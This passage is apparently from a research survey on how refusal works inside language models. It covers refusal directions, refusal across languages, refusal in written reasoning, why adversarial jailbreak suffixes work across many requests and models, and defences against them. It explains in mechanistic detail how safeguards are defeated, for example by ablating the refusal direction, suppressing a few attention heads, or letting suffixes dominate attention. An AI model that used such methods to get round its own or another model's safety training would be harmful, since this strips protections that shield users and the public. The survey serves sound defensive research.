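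Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core of features, with more specialised ones for particular topics and styles. Some specialised features responded to requests for drawings, audio transcription or exact predictions, and others to harassment or crime. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of core and specialised features. Adding any of these directions activates the core, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised features influence the explanation it gives. Adding a combination of only ten refusal features raised refusals of both harmful and benign requests, while random features had much weaker effects.

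Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more closely matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four questions on the same topic and in the same format. Each set included one unanswerable question, often because its subject did not exist, and one that was unsafe to answer. The other two were answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

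A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's activations also distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones 80% to 86% of the time, but a classifier trained on unanswerable questions recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues propose that the model first forms a general signal to refuse, and that features in the upper layers then specify the reason. This is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that removing a safety direction also removed some other refusals. However, a classifier can detect information that the model does not use, so these scores do not show that the two kinds of refusal would fail together.

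### The components behind the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce the refusal direction by removing it from the outputs of individual components in four models. They counted all the attention heads in a layer as one component. Removing the direction from 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream itself. In Gemma 2 2B, this took 13 of 27 components.

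The remaining components had almost no effect on refusal in Gemma and Phi-4-Mini. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, removing the direction from these components alone made the models answer 17.8% and 34.6% of harmful requests, respectively. Siu and colleagues interpret this as greater redundancy in those two models. Their search removed components one at a time and may not have found the smallest possible set, but the results are inconsistent with a single component creating the direction.

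Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the most important attention head in OLMo-3-7B accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific effect on the refusal decision. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. MLP blocks supplied 38% of what the model wrote to its residual stream at the point of decision. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, could decode the refusal decision from the activations of small Qwen models but found no compact site that controlled it.

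Refusal also depends on different information in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo's activations between matched requests and found that refusal depended mainly on a signal of harm, while moral judgement depended on a wider set of moral concepts. The size of that difference is uncertain because the sample had only 42 pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, both depended on the wider set.

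This difference may explain which abilities fail together. Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. This is good evidence that refusal and moral judgement share something in that model. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. The same attempt to remove a safeguard, whether by a developer or an attacker, could therefore damage moral judgement in one model and leave it almost intact in another.

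### Refusal in different languages

If refusal depends on a shared signal, a direction estimated in one language should work in others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this by removing an English direction while models answered in other languages, then repeating the test with directions from three other languages. According to Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, the directions transferred well across the 14 languages in the 2025 study, but the models already refused reliably in all the source languages.

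Ivanova extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance almost unchanged at 6%, while removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%.

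Raw compliance rates can be misleading for Bashkir and Tajik because they start so high. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the possible increase each intervention achieved:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the model's compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%. The corrected score is −1.30, and the negative value means that the model refused more often than before. The Tajik direction scored zero on Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly aligned languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, or 63% of the possible increase.

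These failures do not imply that the model has separate refusal mechanisms for Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests produced poorly separated activations in both languages, so the difference between their averages probably contained little signal. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the shared mechanism can work at least partly in these languages when activated. The problem is more likely that the model often fails to recognise harmful requests in them. The experiment used only one model, and others may represent these languages better.

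### Written reasoning as a second carrier

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can carry a decision to refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 100 harmful requests that it had originally refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied how they handled the written reasoning.

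| Activations pushed away from refusal | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the intervention | 94% |
| No | Rewritten during the intervention | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse, since more harmful requests succeeded without it. The rewritten reasoning also affected the answer after the researchers stopped intervening. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both its activations and the text it has already written.

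But the written reasoning provides little independent protection. When the model could rewrite its reasoning, one intervention changed both the activations and the text, and refusal almost disappeared. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single cause made both safeguards fail. Yang and colleagues changed activations at a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, so the weaker intervention may explain part of the difference from ordinary chat models. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether particular reasoning steps caused the final answer.

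Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal was similarly flexible in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Supplying reasoning that treated a request as harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests tested, while supplying reasoning that excused the request made it answer six of ten harmful ones. These samples are small, but they show that reasoning can change the model's decision in either direction.

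### Single point of failure, bottleneck or distributed mechanism

In many open chat models, the refusal direction is close to a single point of failure for safety refusals if an attacker can change activations or weights. The signal along this direction comes from many components, so damaging one would usually leave much of it intact. Refusal as a whole is best described as a shared bottleneck with several inputs. The model may recognise harm, a missing fact or an impossible task, and any of these can activate a common tendency to refuse. The bottleneck is incomplete, because some refusals survive the loss of the refusal direction, and system prompts and written reasoning can also sustain refusal.

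Researchers could test this account by suppressing the inputs separately. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak stops it refusing. If refusal is a bottleneck, suppressing the harmfulness direction should stop safety refusals but leave refusals of unanswerable questions largely intact. Suppressing the common refusal signal should weaken both. If refusal is distributed, removing any one direction should have only a small effect, and refusal should decline gradually as researchers remove more.

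A gradual decline in refusals would not by itself show whether they depend on one signal, since different refusals can depend on the same signal to different degrees. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that weakened one refusal direction in steps. Refusals to act through software tools failed before refusals in conversation in every model where both broke down. Testing only one level of weakening could have made the two kinds of refusal look independent. Researchers would need to compare several kinds of refusal at several levels, with random directions as a control and more than one estimate of the refusal direction.

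Ordinary failures, in which a model complies with a harmful request although no one has altered its internals, require the opposite test. Researchers could restore the refusal direction to its usual strength and see whether the model then refuses. They would also need to measure whether the model had represented the request as harmful. If it had, and restoring the direction made it refuse, the failure probably occurred at the bottleneck. If it had not, as seems likely for many requests in Bashkir and Tajik, the failure began earlier, and protecting the refusal direction would not have prevented it.

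## Why does one adversarial suffix work on many different requests?

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, usually nonsense to a human reader, that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used automated optimisation to find such suffixes, and reported that many also worked on requests that were not used in the optimisation. This was puzzling because nothing in the suffix refers to the subject of the new request. One suffix can therefore make refusals on unrelated subjects fail together, and using it requires no access to the model's weights or activations.

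In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each from one request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the fraction of these requests it works on. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Universality also depends on the model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried 15 suffixes on 29 requests they had not optimised them for. Mistral-7B complied in 51.3% of cases. In similar tests, Qwen-1.5-14B complied in 5.3%, and Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B in under 1%. The subject of the request mattered much less. On Mistral, suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests and on 79% of requests in a separate category of illegal acts. Wertheizer and colleagues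 conclude that universality comes from weak safety training rather than a basic property of transformers.

### The push away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict when a suffix will work on a new request. They studied four chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then paired each of these 10,000 suffixes with the 99 other requests, which gave 990,000 pairs. A larger language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

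Ball and colleagues measured three quantities. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of a request, and aₛ the activation at the same point when the suffix is present. Let p and pₛ be the parts of a and aₛ that lie along r. Then

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − aₛ · r

orthogonal shift = ‖(aₛ − pₛ) − (a − p)‖

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that activation. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. For example, suppose the refusal direction r has length 1 and points along the first of two axes, and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

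Ball and colleagues then used all three quantities to predict whether each pair would succeed. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
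| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained (marginal R²) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Suffix push was the best predictor of success in every model except Vicuna. In Qwen, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 21, whereas the same increase in orthogonal shift multiplied them by only 1.3. Orthogonal shift had a negative effect in two models. In Vicuna, the request itself mattered most. The requests given to Vicuna vary more in how strongly they activate the refusal direction than those given to the other models, and Vicuna answers some of them without any suffix. The predictions were weakest for Llama 3.2, where few suffixes worked on new requests.

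Ball and colleagues found that a suffix's success on a new request had almost nothing to do with how similar in meaning that request was to the one used to produce the suffix. They measured similarity with both the model's own activations and a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. Similarity by itself explained between 0 and 0.048 of the variance (the marginal R²). Accounting for the particular suffix and request in each pair raised the explained variance to between 0.61 and 0.79. Some suffixes are therefore strong across many requests, and some requests are vulnerable to many suffixes, largely regardless of subject. Some suffixes even failed on the request used to produce them but succeeded on others.

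These results are correlations, so suffix push could be a sign of some other change that causes the model to comply. But a causal role is plausible, because artificially removing the refusal direction is enough to stop many models from refusing. The regression doesn't explain why the same text produces a similar push on requests about different topics.

### How a suffix displaces the request

An adversarial suffix probably works on many different requests because it suppresses the model's activation along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix in Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests. It reduced this activation to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request, where the harmful content is. With the suffix present, their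 attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this explanation on many more suffixes. The formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to write. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers prevented these tokens from attending to the suffix, and nearly every attack failed. When they instead prevented the answer's tokens from attending to the suffix, attacks failed only occasionally. Most attacks also failed when the researchers blocked the formatting tokens' attention to the suffix but started the answer with compliant text, so the suffix must do more than change the model's first few words.

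They also ran the opposite test on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the model complied in most cases. The path from the suffix to these few tokens is therefore necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

To measure how much of the information on this path comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up the attention output at the last formatting token. If Y is the total output of a layer's attention heads there, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

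D = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dominance values of all the tokens add up to 1, so a value near 1 for the suffix means the suffix supplies almost everything the heads add at that position, with little coming from the request.

Suffixes from automated optimisation had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some of the upper layers, they accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the request contributed almost nothing. More universal suffixes also had higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20, one of the layers where the relationship was strongest. The relationship also appeared among failed attacks, so high dominance is not simply a result of the model complying. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

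However, a correlation of 0.55 is only moderate, and many suffixes with similar dominance differ in universality. Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes but not how that contribution affects refusal.

### How the two accounts fit together

Attention dominance explains how a suffix can affect many requests, and suffix push measures the effect that makes the model comply. When the suffix supplies most of the information reaching the last tokens, those tokens receive little of the harmful content that would normally activate the refusal direction. The suffix is also the same in every request, so its contribution should be similar each time, which would explain why the meaning of the request hardly matters. A suffix could also dominate the attention output without moving it away from refusal, which would explain why dominance is an imperfect predictor.

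The link between the two accounts is plausible but poorly tested. Arditi and colleagues observed both effects together, but only for one suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues left the relationship between dominance and previously known directions, including refusal, for later work. A stronger test would measure both dominance and push across the same large set of suffixes, then check whether reducing dominance restores activation along the refusal direction.

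Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, provide further evidence that the added text causes the change. They compared harmful requests with successful attacks on the same requests, using suffixes and several other kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they found about 20 attention heads, mostly in the earliest layers, that contributed to refusal on the original requests but contributed much less during attacks. The added tokens accounted for this drop, while the request's tokens still had much the same effect.

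Suppressing eight of these heads directly made Llama-3 comply with 95% of harmful requests that it had previously refused. Suppressing 21 random heads did so for only 4%. A small group of shared components can therefore make a model stop refusing many different requests at once. Yin and colleagues do not claim that every successful attack works this way, and their sample was unusual. Of roughly 10,000 attacks, only 378 on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 met their criteria, which required the model to refuse the original request and answer the attacked version.

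A further 17 to 19 heads, mostly in the middle layers, became more active during successful attacks. Yin and colleagues interpret this as a signal of harm that survives the attack. The added text also activated these heads, so they may partly be responding to signs of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request. Either way, the signal is useful for detection. The researchers built a detector that reads activations across the model and compared it with the model's own refusals on a set of adversarial requests. For Gemma 2B, the F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.27 for the model's refusals and 0.98 for the detector. The gain was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 0.58 to 0.65.

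The detector and the refusal mechanism share a model, but they do not always fail together. Whether an attack defeats both depends on which internal signals each uses and whether the attack suppresses all of them.

### Other jailbreaks suppress different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three families of jailbreak other than suffixes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that jailbreaks do not all exploit the same weak point. They measured two directions separately. They extracted the first, which tracks whether the model recognises a request as harmful, at the last token of the request. They extracted the second, the refusal direction, at the formatting tokens that follow.

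Jailbreaks that give the model a persona suppressed refusal but not recognition of harm. Jailbreaks that reword the request suppressed recognition of harm but left the refusal direction active. Jailbreaks that disguise the request as a programming task suppressed both, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless requests.

Jailbreaks that reworded the request succeeded even though the refusal direction was active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this direction alone decides whether a model refuses. Chua and colleagues measured the direction in a late layer, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, and activation there may come too late or be too weak to change the answer.

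They also measured the signals while the model was writing its answer. The harm-recognition signal returned strongly during answers to the persona and rewording jailbreaks, and more weakly during answers to requests disguised as code. By then, the model had already started to comply. A system that checks for harm only before the answer begins would miss this signal.

*NeuroBreak* (2025) offers some support for the same distinction. An expert who used its visual analysis tool concluded that some families of attack exploit a shared pathway, while rewritten instructions take a different one. This is one person's interpretation from a case study, so it adds little to the measurements by Chua and colleagues. Their study did not include suffixes, but together with the suffix research it suggests that universality is common to certain families of attack and isn't evidence of a single weakness behind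 all of them.

### Defences aimed at the shared mechanism

If attention dominance causes suffixes to work, reducing it should stop many of them at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by taking the contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens and weakening the 1% with the highest attention weights. This can be done without knowing whether a suffix is present or where it begins. On sets of 1,500 attacks chosen so that about 60% succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following fell by about 2 points or less.

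This is good causal evidence, because one change to the shared mechanism made many different suffixes fail. Some suffixes still worked, which suggests that they need less dominance or use other paths. The experiment also provides little evidence about suffixes that an attacker might create specifically for the modified model.

Chua and colleagues designed their defence, HARC, for jailbreaks that suppress only one of the two safety signals. They fine-tuned each model so that harmful requests would activate both harm recognition and refusal. If h and f are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions, the penalty on a harmful request is

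L = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f)

where m is the target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach m. On harmless requests, a corresponding penalty discourages either signal from becoming active. Chua and colleagues applied the same method to the first part of the answer, where recognition of harm often returns. The formula raises the two signals separately, but after training the two directions had also become more similar in the layers that the researchers targeted.

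With coupling, average attack success across four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. General abilities were almost unchanged. Llama refused fewer harmless requests on one of the two tests of excessive refusal, and Qwen did so on both. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data achieved much of this reduction in attacks, lowering average success to 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The main advantage of coupling is that it reduced attack success further without this side effect.

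The defence worked poorly on requests disguised as code. Attack success on these fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Such requests activate neither signal strongly, so the training has little to reinforce. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC on suffixes or on attacks designed to defeat it. Making the two directions more similar might also help an attacker who can suppress both at once, in which case the coupling would be a new common cause of failure.

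Wertheizer and colleagues tested their defence on universal suffixes. *AnchorRep* trains a model so that the relationships among its activations on harmful requests become less like those in another model, called the anchor. Other training objectives move harmful requests towards refusal and preserve the model's answers to harmless ones. The researchers designed the defence mainly to stop attacks from transferring between models, but it also reduced the success rate of suffixes on new requests within Mistral-7B from 51.3% to 1.8%. The reduction was similar for suffixes made for different subjects. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the defence removed a shared direction that the suffixes exploited.

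That interpretation goes further than the evidence. When Wertheizer and colleagues left out the objective that separates the model from its anchor, the remaining objectives, including the one that moves harmful requests towards refusal, still stopped all attacks from other models. But without the separation, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the full method. The separation may therefore have helped mainly by limiting unnecessary refusals. The researchers did not report the same comparison for suffixes reused on new requests within one model, so the cause of the fall to 1.8% remains uncertain.

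The defended model was still vulnerable to new suffixes. When Wertheizer and colleagues optimised suffixes directly against it, 40% of attacks succeeded, compared with 76% against the original Mistral.

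## Why do attacks carry over from one model to another, and when do they not?

An attack developed on one model often works on others. Zou and colleagues optimised their adversarial suffixes on open models and used them to jailbreak proprietary ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. Other attacks transfer poorly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why two groups had independently failed to transfer image attacks between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

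Transfer has two main explanations. Two systems may contain the same trained part, or two separately trained models may have learned similar geometry, meaning that the angles between features are similar in both models. Some inputs are also hard for every model.

### Systems built on the same part

In 2023, many image generators used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors, to encode the user's prompt. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to two sentences with different meanings, the generator receives nearly the same input for both and will probably get at least one of them wrong. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) used this to find failures without generating any images. Its tool, MULTIMON, searched collections of captions for pairs of sentences that had similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in a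 separate language model. GPT-4 then described the patterns in these pairs and wrote new examples. MULTIMON found 14 patterns, such as ignoring negation or treating "a few" and "many" as the same.

Tong and colleagues tested 100 of the new pairs, giving each to one of four image generators. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs from a version of the tool that started from random captions. They also found errors in video and 3D generators. For example, a video generator asked for "a wind turbine at rest" showed it turning.

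The researchers attribute these common failures to CLIP, which all the systems probably used. But when they gave 27 prompts to DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder called T5, and to DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary, about 70% of the prompts failed on each system. Many of the failures evidently do not require CLIP, although the 70% rate may not be typical because the researchers had chosen these prompts to illustrate their paper. Tong and colleagues suggest that different encoders may share blind spots because of gaps in their training data.

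Some failures seem to depend on the encoder. The researchers ran MULTIMON on T5 and found that T5 confused sentences with ambiguous pronouns. These prompts caused errors in a generator that used T5 but not in one that used CLIP. A stronger test would change only the encoder, but this would be expensive because most generators would need retraining to work with the new encoder's vectors. For the same reason, repairing CLIP would not immediately repair the systems built on it.

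Language models can inherit weaknesses in a similar way. *One Leak Away* (2025) optimised jailbreaks on several pretrained models, tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each, and found that the fine-tuned models inherited vulnerabilities from the pretrained ones. An attacker with access to a public pretrained model can therefore prepare attacks on private products built from it.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

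Separately trained models have no weights in common, but they may still respond to inputs in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues show with a simple example why this lets some attacks transfer and not others. Suppose a network converts an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

One network computes its output from an internal vector φ(x) and output weights w. A second uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw instead, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input that fools one will also fool the other.

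If an attacker adds the same vector δ directly to each network's internal vector, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large. With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

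Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Altered images usually fooled classifiers they had not been optimised for, while alterations to internal activations rarely did. The main exception was alterations to the first layer, where the classifiers' representations had probably diverged least. They also optimised soft prompts, which are vectors fed straight into a language model in place of words, and these mostly had no effect on other models.

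The same distinction may explain why image attacks fail to transfer. Many vision-language models convert a picture into vectors and insert them into a language model, so altering the picture is rather like attacking the activations. Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks could transfer when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. Text suffixes did not need this alignment. Suffixes optimised on two vision-language models worked on other models between 0% and 100% of the time, and there was some sign that they transferred better between models built on the same language model.

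### Similarity between models

Real models do not behave identically, so it matters how similar they must be for attacks to transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model.

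The researchers recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. They measured the similarity of two models' internals by the Jaccard index of their lists. Rotating one model's activations does not change this measure. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure reflects general representations more than anything specific to refusal.

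The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for jailbreaks to transfer. Similarity and transfer were more strongly related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added examples of the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the Qwen model then worked better on the Gemma model, and the same happened with two other pairs of models.

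This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but besides changing geometry, imitation could teach a model the other's tone or its habits in interpreting instructions, and either might affect which jailbreaks work. The increase in transfer did not closely follow the increase in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues think this may be because they measured similarity at only one layer.

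### How superposition creates weaknesses

Superposition is a more specific explanation of why geometry matters. Because features in superposition overlap, an attacker can change one by slightly changing many others. This effect is easy to calculate in a linear network.

Suppose a layer stores n features in d dimensions, and each feature has a direction wᵢ of length 1. Features with strengths x₁ to xₙ produce the activation

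h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The network reads the first feature by taking the dot product of h with w₁:

w₁ · h = x₁ + x₂(w₁ · w₂) + … + xₙ(w₁ · wₙ)

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference from other features. If an attacker changes the strengths by δ₁ to δₙ, the read-out changes by

δ₁(w₁ · w₁) + δ₂(w₁ · w₂) + … + δₙ(w₁ · wₙ)

Let the total size of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), be ε. The read-out moves furthest when the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with w₁. The largest possible shift is then

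ε √((w₁ · w₁)² + (w₁ · w₂)² + … + (w₁ · wₙ)²)

If the features are spread evenly, the sum under the square root is the same for any direction of length 1. Adding it up over d perpendicular axes gives n, because each feature contributes its squared length, which is 1. The sum for one direction is therefore n/d, and the largest shift is

ε √(n/d)

Three features in two dimensions point 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. One feature's squared dot products with all three, including itself, add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the largest shift is √1.5 ε, or about 1.22ε. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the largest shift is about 3.2ε. Without superposition, the features can all be at right angles, and the largest shift is ε.

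In the larger example, only a tenth of the shift comes from changing the target feature. The rest comes from the 9,999 other features, which typically overlap with it by only 0.03 each. A random change of the same total size would usually move the read-out by about 0.03ε, or a hundredth of the worst case. A network can therefore work well on ordinary inputs, where the interference mostly cancels out, and still be vulnerable to an attacker who makes the interference add up.

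### Tests in small networks

The calculation leaves out the non-linear steps that help real networks suppress interference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) included such a step in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, because networks use more superposition when features are rare. They then changed each input by 10% of the average input's length and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

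Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions, w and −w. The linear formula predicts no dip, because two features per dimension should give a shift of 1.41ε. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this result. It may occur because these networks set negative read-outs to zero. When one feature in a pair is active, it pushes the other's read-out below zero, and a small change may not raise it above zero again.

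Gorton and Lewis also trained networks on attacked inputs, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. But the networks became more robust than one would expect from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number. Image classifiers trained on attacked images also showed signs of less superposition. However, the researchers had no way to vary superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability there.

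In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured transfer as well as vulnerability. Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to choose the class with the most. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and those found by automated search closely matched those predicted from the feature geometry (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97).

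The researchers then trained networks from different random seeds and tested whether attacks on one worked on another. When evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often appearing together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

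The structure of the data can therefore give separately trained networks the same weakness. One network's arrangement of features may be a rotated version of another's, but rotation doesn't change the angles between features, and the best attack on the input depends only on those angles. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' result that rotation blocks attacks on activations but not on inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. In a ten-class task, they used the geometry of that layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Classifiers trained from different seeds also had similar patterns of interference.

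They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but do not claim it is necessary. Attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a large network that weakness may not come from superposition. Unlike the attacks in these experiments, jailbreaks replace whole words or tokens, whereas the formula assumes small, continuous changes. The formula explains how overlapping features can create a shared weakness, but it can't predict how often a jailbreak will transfer.

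### Identical training, different failures

If the training data largely determined a language model's weaknesses, two models trained on the same data should fail on the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 different selections of text, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order.

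Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. They call the list of these rates the model's vulnerability profile. They calculated the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models. Random variation in the answers would make even identical models look somewhat different, so they divided each correlation by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ measure how consistent each model's profile is between two halves of its answers.

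| | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between vulnerability profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that reliably work on one model and also on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most vulnerable tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates that reverse on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

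Most of the drop in correlation between models comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well lowers it only a little more. Models from the same run were more correlated than models from different runs in all 25 recipes. One set of 1,212 prompts combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that wrap around a request. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another run on the same data.

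A vulnerability profile is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched each model to the most similar profile among all 75 runs and identified the correct run every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98% of the time. A similar test identified the data recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. Developers who choose better data may therefore reduce the number of successful jailbreaks without being able to predict which ones will still work.

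### Repeating a run from the same seed

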